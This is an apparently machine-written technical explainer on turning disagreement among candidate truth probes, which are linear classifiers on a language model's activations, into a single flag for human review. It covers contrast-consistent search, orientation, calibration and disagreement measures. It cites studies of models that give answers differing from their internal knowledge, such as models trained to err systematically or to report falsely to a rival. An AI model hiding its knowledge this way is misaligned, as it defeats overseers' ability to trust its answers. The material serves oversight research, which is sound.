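# How to Turn Disagreement Among Candidate Truth Probes into One Flag

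## What candidate truth probes are and why several survive

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and outputs a probability that a given statement is true. Researchers train these probes because a model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. If the model still computes whether a statement is true, a probe might be able to read the result from its internal state.

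A search for a truth probe can return several that fit the evidence equally well. The overseer (the person or team responsible for checking the model) must then pick one or find a use for the whole set. One use is to flag statements on which the probes disagree and send them to a person.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Most work on truth probes uses the activations at the last token of a statement, because by then the model has processed everything before it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements far along that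 direction get a probability near 1.

Researchers usually fit a probe's weights using many statements with known truth values. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that the signal comes from the model rather than the probe. On statements about animals, their probes reached an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers and retrained the probes, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

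It is less obvious why a system that learned to predict the next word should hold such a signal. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear near other true statements, and false near false. The model first memorised individual facts. With more training, it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later text. This is one way truth can become a useful feature. They also found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

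### Contrast-consistent search

The usual method's weak point is that it needs labels, which people can supply only for questions they can check. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use labels. It relies on a logical property of truth, that Yes and No cannot both be correct answers to a clear question.

CCS starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by Yes and once by No. The two texts form a contrast pair. The method records the activations for each and then subtracts the average of all the Yes texts from every Yes text, and the average of all the No texts from every No text. Without this step the largest difference within a pair would be the trivial one, the final word. A linear probe then turns each half of the pair into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the Yes text and p⁻ for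 the No text. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so even a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy it. The confidence penalty rules out such a probe, because this penalty is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and a result above 0.5 means Yes.

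A probe that gets every answer right can have the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the Yes text and 0.2 to the No text. The penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, and the averaged answer is 0.85, a Yes. A probe that gives 0.2 to the Yes text and 0.9 to the No text has the same penalties, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both formulas unchanged, but its averaged answer is 0.15, a No. Flipping the sign of all the weights and the constant is slightly different, because it replaces each p by 1 − p. That preserves the loss exactly only where p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, which is where training pushes them. A probe's orientation is which end of its scale means true, and fixing it takes outside information, such as a few labels. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round on the test questions and kept the better accuracy.

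Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, but left one model, T0, out of their averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe with full access to labels. In one model, a misleading prefix cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. So CCS recovered something about truth that the outputs did not show, but the 2022 experiments did not address whether it was the only such thing to be found.

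### How many candidates there are

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, did not expect plain CCS to find the right feature every time. A model of human text presumably also represents something like "what a person would say", and that feature passes the same consistency test. But he argued that there should be few truth-like features. A model can predict text better by computing whether a statement is true, and perhaps also whether people would think it true. Computing whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true is unlikely to help unless the prompt mentions him.

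This led to a plan to run something like CCS to find one truth-like feature, then look for another that also has a low loss but is decorrelated with the first, and so on until the list is complete. Each probe on the list is a candidate, meaning that it might track what the model treats as true. If Burns was right, one of them, the truth-tracking candidate, does so even on questions that people cannot check. A spurious candidate tracks something else, such as human opinion, that matches the truth on only some questions.

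Picking one candidate out of eight takes three bits of information, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining at this stage, and he thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference. He also hoped to find those bits without labels. On a question too hard for any person, the feature for "what a person would say" should be near 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own verdict should be near 0 or 100 percent. He presented all of this as conjecture about future, more capable models.

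Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried a version of the enumeration on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He kept only datasets that a labelled probe could classify with at least 90 percent accuracy. He ran CCS, then ran it again, requiring the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the old one, and repeated this for 20 rounds. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for a probe trained on all datasets together, the first direction scored 92 percent and the second scored 91.

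He also tested untrained probes, and random directions averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easy datasets. This is partly because the scoring rule counts a probe with 25 percent accuracy as having 75 percent. Burns replied that going from 75 to 95 percent still cuts errors to a fifth, but he accepted random probes as the proper baseline. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used this baseline in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They drew ten million random probes and found that reasonably discriminating ones were somewhat common.

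Roger reported that combinations of good candidates are often good candidates too, once their scale and constant are adjusted. He reasoned that if each of his 20 directions can be in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and identifying the right one takes at least 20 bits. He left the experiments on combinations out of the essay, so his report is the only evidence that combinations are often good candidates.

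Replying in a comment under Roger's essay, Burns agreed that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction. But he cared about how many candidates sort statements differently, and for his purposes, 20 orthogonal directions that produce roughly the same division into true and false would count as one. A toy case from the same discussion shows how orthogonal directions can agree. If every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate axis is a perfect classifier, so all the axes classify every statement the same way even though they are orthogonal. Burns found support in another of Roger's results. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation, brought every probe's accuracy down to about 50 percent.

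Burns has the stronger argument for the statements Roger tested. If one probe is right 92 percent of the time and another 91 percent, they can differ on at most 17 percent of statements, whatever the angle between them. But that limit holds only for the kind of statement on which someone measured their accuracy. Two probes can agree on nearly all the statements a person can check but disagree on those a person can't, and Roger's experiments could not detect this because they measured only accuracy and angles.

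Later studies have found both patterns. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes sets of orthogonal directions that all act as the same truth concept, as Burns would expect. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The type of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes from different tasks mostly point in very different directions, and that a probe transfers to another task only when its direction lines up with that of the other task's probe.

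Truth probes can fail badly on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes against a baseline that uses only the wording. Probes trained on "larger than" statements had accuracies of 0.07 and 0.55 in two models on "smaller than" statements; at 0.07, nearly every answer was backwards. But probes from the same published work that were trained on both kinds of comparison reached 0.97 on Spanish-English translations.

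Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the clearest example of two candidates that look alike but behave differently. In a small game, a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally turns, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those turns could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained two such probes, each under a different wording of the instructions, and tested both under the second wording. Both were perfect on new ally turns, but on the same set of rival turns they scored AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.080, which means the lower-scoring probe ranked the bits almost perfectly in reverse. The probes were trained on labels rather than with CCS, and the game states the bit in the prompt, so the result does not show how often this happens when a model must work out the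 truth for itself. It does show that candidates can sort statements differently, which is what Burns's test checks, even when no ally turn distinguishes them.

None of these studies counts the functionally different candidates in a model. Burns's three bits and Roger's twenty are both still open.

### Why flag instead of choosing

The surviving candidates are those the evidence has not ruled out. Choosing one requires evidence that separates it from the others. In Jayabahu's game, no number of further ally turns would have supplied that evidence. An overseer whose labels cover only checkable questions may be in the same position, with no honest way to choose among the survivors.

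The overseer can flag a statement without knowing which surviving candidate is correct. It takes one survivor as the reference candidate and uses its answer by default. The other survivors are its rivals. When a rival contradicts the reference on a statement, the overseer sends that statement to a person.

Suppose the truth-tracking candidate is among the survivors and classifies a statement correctly. If the reference misclassifies that statement, the two must disagree, because there are only two possible labels. At least one rival therefore disagrees with the reference on every such error, and the overseer doesn't need to know which one. The argument also holds when the reference is the truth-tracking candidate, since then there is no error to catch.

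A wrong reference answer can go unflagged, which is a miss, for three reasons. The search may never have found the truth-tracking candidate, or the overseer may have discarded it. The candidate may be oriented the wrong way, with true and false swapped. Or the model itself may be mistaken about the statement, so that even a perfect reading of what it treats as true is wrong and may agree with the reference. A false alarm is a flag on a statement that the reference answered correctly, and each rival candidate adds some through its own errors.

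Averaging is the more familiar way to use several candidates at once, but it gives no such protection, because the wrong candidates can outweigh the one that is right. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) combined up to 256 probes into weighted sums, hoping that at least one probe tracked truth. The sums helped against some misleading features but did not solve the problem. Their tests extended earlier work by Farquhar and others, which showed that CCS can find a probe that tracks a conspicuous feature, such as a character's stated opinion, instead of correctness.

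Flagging also avoids much of the dispute over how many candidate directions there are. Twenty directions that classify every statement the same way never disagree, so they raise no more flags than one of them would. Near-copies that differ slightly can add flags, so an overseer may want to group them.

The nearest published precedent is an experiment by Mallen and colleagues. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was Bob. For each question, they combined the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list and measured how far that list was from the pattern on Alice's easy questions. This distance could be used to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over datasets. The method detects an unusual pattern across layers, which is related to disagreement among candidates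 but not the same. They also set no threshold above which a statement would be flagged, and warned that choosing one could be difficult when the trusted examples are all easy. No published work seems to have tested a disagreement threshold on truth probes themselves, so much of the method has to come from statistics and work on other classifiers.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an overseer has eight surviving candidates, which is three bits in Burns's terms. Five are strong, and one of these serves as the reference. The other three are weak, meaning they are often wrong because they carry little information about truth. The overseer also has 2,000 unlabeled statements and another 150 with trusted labels, drawn at random from the same source. Trusted labels are true-or-false verdicts that there is good reason to believe.

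| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Strong candidates, each right on 95 percent of statements | 5, including the reference |
| Weak candidates, each right on 70 percent | 3 |
| Unlabelled statements | 2,000 |
| Trusted labels for fixing orientation | 20 |
| Trusted labels for deciding which candidates to remove | 50 |
| Trusted labels for setting the threshold | 80 |

The candidates err independently of one another. No candidate is right every time, so the guarantee above becomes probabilistic. The reference should be wrong on about 100 of the 2,000 statements. Each of those errors goes uncontradicted only if all four strong rivals and all three weak ones err on the same statement, which has a probability of 0.05⁴ × 0.3³, or about one in six million.

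That figure is far too optimistic because it assumes the probes err independently. Real probes read the same activations and will share many mistakes. If the four strong rivals always erred where the reference did, only the three weak ones could disagree with it. Those three would all be wrong together 2.7 percent of the time, leaving about three of the 100 errors unflagged. The example also leaves out spurious candidates, and because its labels come from the same source as its statements, it cannot represent questions that no one can check.

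## Giving every candidate the same direction and scale

The worked example assumed that all eight candidates point the same way. A search like CCS doesn't ensure this, because swapping true and false in a probe leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose one of the strong rivals is swapped. With the correct orientation, it would contradict the reference on 190 of the 2,000 statements (9.5 percent). Swapped, it contradicts the reference on the other 1,810, so a flag that includes this rival sends nearly every statement to a person.

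A difference in scale does less damage than a difference in direction but is harder to fix. One candidate may output 0.98 for statements that are true only 70 percent of the time, while another outputs 0.70 for the same statements. Their verdicts match, so the difference doesn't affect a flag that compares only verdicts. A flag that measures the distance between probabilities will show a gap of 0.28, due entirely to the first candidate's overconfidence.

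### Orientation from trusted labels

The simplest way to orient a candidate is to count how many of its verdicts match the trusted labels. With 20 labels, the overseer keeps a candidate that matches more than 10 and flips one that matches fewer than 10, replacing each output p with 1 − p. If a candidate matches exactly 10, the overseer adds one more label to break the tie.

If a candidate is right with probability a on each statement, the chance that the count wrongly reverses it is the binomial probability of nine or fewer matches:

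P(wrong reversal) = Σ C(20, k) aᵏ (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 9

| Candidate is right on | Chance of wrong reversal | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of statements | under 0.001 percent | under 0.001 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 70 percent | 1.7 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 55 percent | 25 percent | 16 percent |

Twenty labels are plenty for the strong candidates. The three weak ones are each right 70 percent of the time, and the chance that the count reverses at least one of them is about 5 percent. A reversed candidate would contradict the reference on 68 percent of statements instead of 32 percent. Reversals are most common near 55 percent accuracy, but they matter least there. Such a candidate contradicts the reference on about half of all statements in either direction.

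Counting matches assumes that 0.5 is a sensible cutoff for the candidate, and often it isn't. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to separate correct from incorrect medical answers in four language models. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, had another language model rewrite every pair in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial), and trained the probes on the textbook versions alone. On clinical notes, one model's probe ranked answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.613. But its accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was only 53.5 percent, and the published scores imply that only 15 of 200 answers scored above the cutoff. A count over 20 labels would reverse a candidate with that accuracy about 30 percent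 of the time.

AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the outputs. The overseer computes it on the labelled statements and flips the candidate if the result is below 0.5. For the clinical-note probe, with ten true and ten false labels, this would cut the chance of a wrong reversal to roughly 20 percent. EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on CCS, set the direction of its own probes this way.

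### Orientation from agreement with other candidates

Unlabelled statements also carry information about orientation. Two candidates that are both better than chance will agree more often than unrelated ones would, and if one of them is reversed they will agree less often. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, made this exact for classifiers in general. They wrote each verdict as +1 or −1 and assumed that, among true statements and among false ones, the classifiers err independently. The covariance between the verdicts of classifiers i and j is then

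(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on true and false statements. The term b is the share of statements that are true minus the share that are false. The factor 2π − 1 is positive for a classifier that beats chance and negative for a reversed one, so the covariance between two classifiers is positive when they point the same way. Covariance is better than counting agreements because two candidates that call nearly everything false will usually agree even if they point in opposite directions.

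The signs of the covariances sort the candidates into two groups that point in opposite directions, but they don't show which group has true and false the right way round. Parisi and colleagues settled this by assuming that most classifiers are better than chance. An overseer with a few labels can do better by using them to orient the reference, then orienting every rival by its agreement with the reference.

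Comparing candidates with the reference on unlabelled statements helps the weakest candidates most. Suppose half of the 2,000 unlabelled statements are true. A candidate with 55 percent accuracy should agree with the reference on about 1,090 of them, which is four standard deviations above the 1,000 expected by chance. A wrong reversal would then happen in fewer than one in 10,000 draws, compared with a quarter of draws when using 20 labels alone.

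The method fails when many candidates share a target other than truth. Parisi and colleagues call such a group a cartel. In their simulations of 100 classifiers, their method of combining verdicts remained almost perfect when 20 of the classifiers belonged to a cartel, but every method failed once the cartel was large enough. Among truth probes, spurious candidates that track what a person would say could form a cartel. Such a cartel doesn't harm orientation on ordinary statements, because human opinion and truth mostly coincide there and all the candidates agree.

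Orienting candidates on popular misconceptions can hide the disagreements an overseer needs to see. Suppose five of eight candidates track human opinion, and the overseer orients all eight on a set made up mostly of misconceptions. The truth-tracking candidate contradicts the majority on most of the set, so the rule flips it. It then agrees with the opinion-tracking candidates about the misconceptions. Using rival turns to orient the two probes in Jayabahu's game would likewise have hidden the conflict between them.

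The overseer should therefore orient the candidates on ordinary statements and keep that orientation when moving to harder ones. This assumes that the direction carries over, which it did not for one of the "larger than" probes described earlier. But such a reversal at least shows up as widespread disagreement, and re-orienting the candidates on the harder statements would remove that evidence.

### The bias term and contrast pairs

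The constant that a linear probe adds to its weighted sum is known as the bias term. The result is a score s, which becomes a probability through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Changing the bias term shifts every score by the same amount, which moves the dividing line between true and false. Multiplying every score by 3 leaves the dividing line in place but makes the probabilities more extreme. So two candidates can rank all statements identically and still output very different probabilities.

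Contrast pairs remove part of the problem. The CCS answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, so a bias that raises both scores equally can change the confidence but not the verdict. Suppose the Yes text has a score of 1 and the No text a score of −1. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the answer is 0.73. If the bias term rises by 2, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.73, and the answer falls to 0.61.

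Taking half the difference between the two scores cancels the bias term. In this example the result is 1 in both cases, which converts to 0.73. EleutherAI also subtracts the scores within each pair and reports that this is often necessary for good performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, do something similar with probes that detect when a model states something it believes to be false. They ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it answered truthfully, fill in "Yes." and then "No." as its reply, and subtract one probe score from the other. This removes any bias from the surrounding conversation.

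### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Even with the bias gone, an output of 0.9 need not mean that a statement has a 90 percent chance of being true. CCS gives no reason to expect it, since its confidence penalty rewards extreme outputs and its training never uses a label. Probability calibration corrects the outputs so that about 80 percent of statements given 0.8 are true. Platt scaling does this by passing the score through a new logistic function with two adjustable numbers, a slope a and a constant c:

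q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + c))

The overseer chooses the a and c that make the trusted labels most probable, which is an ordinary logistic regression with one input. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature T:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(s/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the constant fixed at zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A score of 0 still gives 0.5, so temperature scaling never changes a verdict, whereas Platt scaling can because its constant moves the dividing line. Neither method changes the order of the statements as long as the slope is positive. If a Platt fit gives a negative slope, the opposite orientation matches the labels better, so the fit also checks the earlier orientation step.

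When there are few labels, temperature scaling is the better choice for scores from contrast pairs, because the subtraction within each pair has already removed the bias term. Scores from single statements haven't been corrected this way, so they need the constant term in Platt scaling. In either case, the fit should use the raw scores instead of probabilities, because rounding probabilities to 1.000 erases the differences among the highest scores.

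The worked example has no labels set aside for calibration. The overseer can reuse the 20 labels for orientation and the 50 for removing candidates, but should not use the 80 reserved for the threshold. Calibrating on only the 20 orientation labels would be risky, especially for strong candidates. A candidate with 95 percent accuracy gets all 20 right 36 percent of the time, and then the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every output into 0 or 1. Among five such candidates, there is an 89 percent chance that this happens to at least one. With 70 labels, the chance for each candidate falls to about 3 percent. Limiting the temperature also helps. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which calibrates the confidence that language models state in words, searches only between 0.1 and 100. An overseer worried about overconfidence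 could set the lower limit at 1, so that calibration never makes a candidate more confident.

A simple check on the result is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. Giving 0.98 to a false statement adds 0.96 to the sum, while giving it 0.70 adds 0.49. The score also reflects how well the candidate separates true from false, so it is most useful for comparing the same candidate before and after calibration. The overseer should compute it on labels that the fit did not use, for example by leaving out a tenth of them at a time.

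### A rival before and after rescaling

Suppose a weak rival in the worked example gives every statement a probability of either 0.98 or 0.02 and is right 70 percent of the time. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89. Dividing that score by a temperature of 4.6 gives 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The rival's outputs become 0.70 and 0.30, and its expected Brier score falls from 0.288 to 0.210. The original score was worse than that of always answering 0.5.

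| Reference | Rival before | Gap before | Rival after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

In the first row, rescaling removes a gap that came from overconfidence alone. In the second, the two verdicts conflict, and a sizeable gap remains. In the third, rescaling has the unwanted effect of moving two candidates that both lean towards true further apart. Well-calibrated probabilities mean the same thing for both candidates, but they can still differ this much because the rival carries less information than the reference, which makes it less confident.

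With fewer labels, the overseer also knows the rival's new outputs less precisely. With 20 labels, the standard error of the rival's accuracy is about 10 percentage points, so an accuracy of 0.70 could easily have come out as 0.60 or 0.80. With 70 labels, the range is roughly 0.65 to 0.75.

### Evidence on calibrating linear probes

The most relevant test is by Mishra and colleagues, who calibrated on about 100 labelled answers, a right and a wrong one for each of 50 questions, and tested on the other half of their held-out data. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts the outputs into bins and averages the difference between the mean output in a bin and the share of its statements that are true. Zero is perfect, and by convention anything below 0.05 counts as well calibrated. They also tried isotonic regression, a more flexible method that replaces the logistic curve with a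 staircase that never goes down.

| Writing style | Raw error | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw outputs were far too extreme. One likely reason is that each probe had between 2,304 and 4,096 weights but learned from only 800 statements. A probe with more weights than training statements can usually separate those statements perfectly, and further training then enlarges the weights, which pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Platt scaling removed 60 percent of the error on average, but the error stayed above 0.05 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style.

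The paper attributes isotonic regression's poor results to overfitting, which is a danger with tens of labels because each step of the fitted function depends on only a few of them. If the five highest-scoring labelled statements all happen to be true, isotonic regression gives 1.0 to every later statement in that range. Yet if the true rate there is 90 percent, all five will be true 59 percent of the time. This error is especially bad for a disagreement flag because it brings back the extreme outputs that calibration was supposed to remove. But a small sample can't fully explain the results above, since isotonic regression nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook statements and fell well behind only on styles the probes hadn't trained on.

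The same experiments show that a probe's scale can be wrong for a new kind of statement even when its ranking is still mostly right. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook statements, 0.97 on the patient style, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on the colloquial style. Mishra and colleagues chose these cutoffs on the test data, which exaggerates the differences somewhat, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. Average AUROC fell by only about 0.10. An overseer should calibrate on statements written like the ones to be flagged.

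Bao and colleagues provide some further support for Platt scaling. They applied it to one of their four types of probe, a linear support vector machine. That probe had the best accuracy and calibration when they moved from simple statements to question answering. They didn't apply Platt scaling to the other three types, so the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of the probe type. For some of those three, adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

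With far more labels, an overseer could train the probe to be calibrated. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on about 23,000 examples by minimising the Brier score. Their probes predict whether a language model acting as a judge has reached the right verdict, not whether a statement is true. On new examples of the correctness tasks, the probes' expected calibration error was 0.018 to 0.075 across six judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark not used in training, the probes were underconfident, with errors of 0.067 to 0.190, and the stated confidence was better calibrated for all six judges. A scale fitted on thousands of labels can therefore still be wrong for a set of questions with a different share of right answers.

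### Rescaling without labels

An overseer with no labels to spare can still rescale the candidates' outputs to look alike. Rank scaling replaces each output with its percentile among the 2,000 unlabelled statements, so that every candidate's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Equal-variance scaling takes each candidate's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. No one seems to have tested either method as part of a disagreement flag on truth probes, but simple arithmetic shows what they lose.

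Rank scaling puts half the statements above 0.5, however many are true. Suppose only 30 percent are true and two candidates both separate true from false perfectly. The true statements take the top 30 percent of the ranks, and the next 20 percent go to false statements, which are then counted as true. If the two candidates order the false statements independently, they will disagree on 29 percent of all statements, even though they agreed on every statement before scaling. Moving the cutoff to the 70th percentile fixes this, but the overseer must know the share of true statements, and estimating that share requires labels.

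Equal-variance scaling handles the same case better. If each candidate scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1, the average is −0.4, which still lies between the two groups, so no verdict changes. But this scaling is more sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme scores can inflate the standard deviation and squeeze the other scores together.

Both methods also discard the difference in accuracy between strong and weak candidates. Calibration would give typical outputs near 0.95 to a candidate that is right 95 percent of the time, and near 0.70 to one that is right 70 percent of the time. Label-free scaling gives both the same spread, so a weak candidate that disagrees when it is wrong produces as large a gap as a strong candidate that disagrees when it is right.

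## Ways to measure disagreement

Once the candidates share a direction and a scale, the overseer needs a rule that turns their outputs for a statement into one number. Most such rules come from research on predictive multiplicity, which occurs when classifiers with almost the same accuracy give different answers in individual cases. Researchers call a collection of such classifiers a Rashomon set. The surviving candidates resemble a Rashomon set because they all fit the evidence about equally well.

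In the formulas below, K is the number of candidates, including the reference, and p₁ to p_K are the probabilities they assign to a statement. p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest of these probabilities.

### Measures that count verdicts

The simplest measure is sign disagreement:

S = 1 if p_max > 0.5 and p_min < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

There are only two verdicts and the reference is one of the candidates, so S is 1 exactly when some rival contradicts the reference. The earlier argument that a correct truth-tracking candidate exposes every error of the reference relies on this rule. Its drawback is that it treats outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 as disagreeing as much as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

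A dead zone around 0.5 removes these marginal conflicts. With a half-width of d, the rule becomes:

S_d = 1 if p_max > 0.5 + d and p_min < 0.5 − d, and 0 otherwise

With a dead zone of d = 0.1 on either side of 0.5, a statement is flagged only if one candidate scores it above 0.6 and another scores it below 0.4. This can hide serious errors. Suppose the reference gives a false statement 0.55 and the truth-tracking candidate gives it 0.02. The reference's score is inside the dead zone, so the statement isn't flagged unless another candidate scores it above 0.6. An overseer who uses a dead zone should therefore also send a person every statement that the reference scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

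The minority vote share takes account of how many candidates are on each side. If n_T candidates say true and n_F say false, it is

V = min(n_T, n_F) / K

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call this the conflict ratio. It is 0 when all the candidates agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The paper proposes using it to tell users of a high-risk AI system which people's cases an equally accurate model might have decided differently. It also defines δ-ambiguity, the share of cases in a dataset whose conflict ratio is above δ. Setting δ to 0 gives an older measure called ambiguity. An overseer can compute δ-ambiguity on the 2,000 unlabelled statements to find out in advance what share a vote threshold of δ would flag, and therefore the reviewers' workload.

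A low vote share can also mean that the candidates are too much alike. In a simulation by Frohnapfel and colleagues, half of the points lay in a region where the labels were completely mixed, so a representative set of models should have split evenly there. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, but the trees behaved much alike in that region. When they trained 200 trees, each on 800 points resampled from the 8,000, the conflict ratios came close to the right values. Truth probes fitted to one set of statements could similarly all pick up the same chance patterns in that set. Refitting the probes on resampled statements is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

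### Measures that use the probabilities

The probability gap is the distance between the two most extreme candidates:

G = p_max − p_min

The highest and lowest scores, whose difference is the gap G, can both come from rival probes. If the reference probe gives 0.70 and two rivals give 0.95 and 0.45, G is 0.50, although each rival is only 0.25 from the reference. An overseer who cares only about the reference can instead use the largest distance between it and any rival, which is always between half of G and all of G.

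The mean pairwise gap averages the distance over every pair of candidates:

M = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

The log-odds gap replaces each probability with the natural logarithm of its odds before subtracting:

L = ln(p_max / (1 − p_max)) − ln(p_min / (1 − p_min))

A candidate's log-odds are its calibrated score, the number that goes into the logistic function, so L is simply the difference between the highest and lowest scores. This has an advantage when the share of true statements changes. Suppose two candidates are calibrated on a set that is half true, and they give a statement 0.95 and 0.50. In a new set where only 20 percent of statements are true, correctly adjusted probabilities would be 0.83 and 0.20. The probability gap rises from 0.45 to 0.63, while the log-odds gap stays at 2.94, because the adjustment subtracts the same amount from both scores.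 (This assumes that the candidates still score true statements as before, and false ones too.)

Information measures start from entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a probability in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

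J = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

J separates disagreement from shared uncertainty. If ten candidates all output 0.5, both terms are 1 and J is 0. If five output 0 and five output 1, the average is still 0.5, but each candidate is certain, so J is 1.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, use the same difference but give each candidate a weight wₖ and choose the weights that make it as large as possible:

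C = max over w of [H(Σ wₖpₖ) − Σ wₖH(pₖ)]

Rashomon Capacity is 2 to the power C. On a true-or-false question, it ranges from 1, when all candidates give the same probability of true, to 2, when one gives a probability of 1 and another gives 0. Adding a candidate never lowers it, a property Hsu and Calmon required of a good measure.

When there are two labels, the candidates with the highest and lowest probabilities are provably enough to determine Rashomon Capacity. Moving weight from a candidate in the middle to these two, while keeping the average probability the same, leaves the entropy of the average unchanged but lowers the average entropy, which increases the difference between them. Rashomon Capacity therefore depends on the same two candidates as the probability gap, but it treats gaps near certainty as larger. For example, a gap of 0.1 gives a capacity of 1.005 between 0.45 and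 0.55, and 1.04 between 0.9 and 1.

### Four pairs of candidates

The measures come apart even with only two candidates.

| Outputs | Sign disagreement | Same, with dead zone 0.4–0.6 | Probability gap | Log-odds gap | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.48 | yes | no | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 0.97, 0.60 | no | no | 0.37 | 3.07 | 0.168 | 1.13 |
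| 0.95, 0.05 | yes | yes | 0.90 | 5.89 | 0.714 | 1.64 |
| 0.999, 0.95 | no | no | 0.05 | 3.96 | 0.022 | 1.02 |

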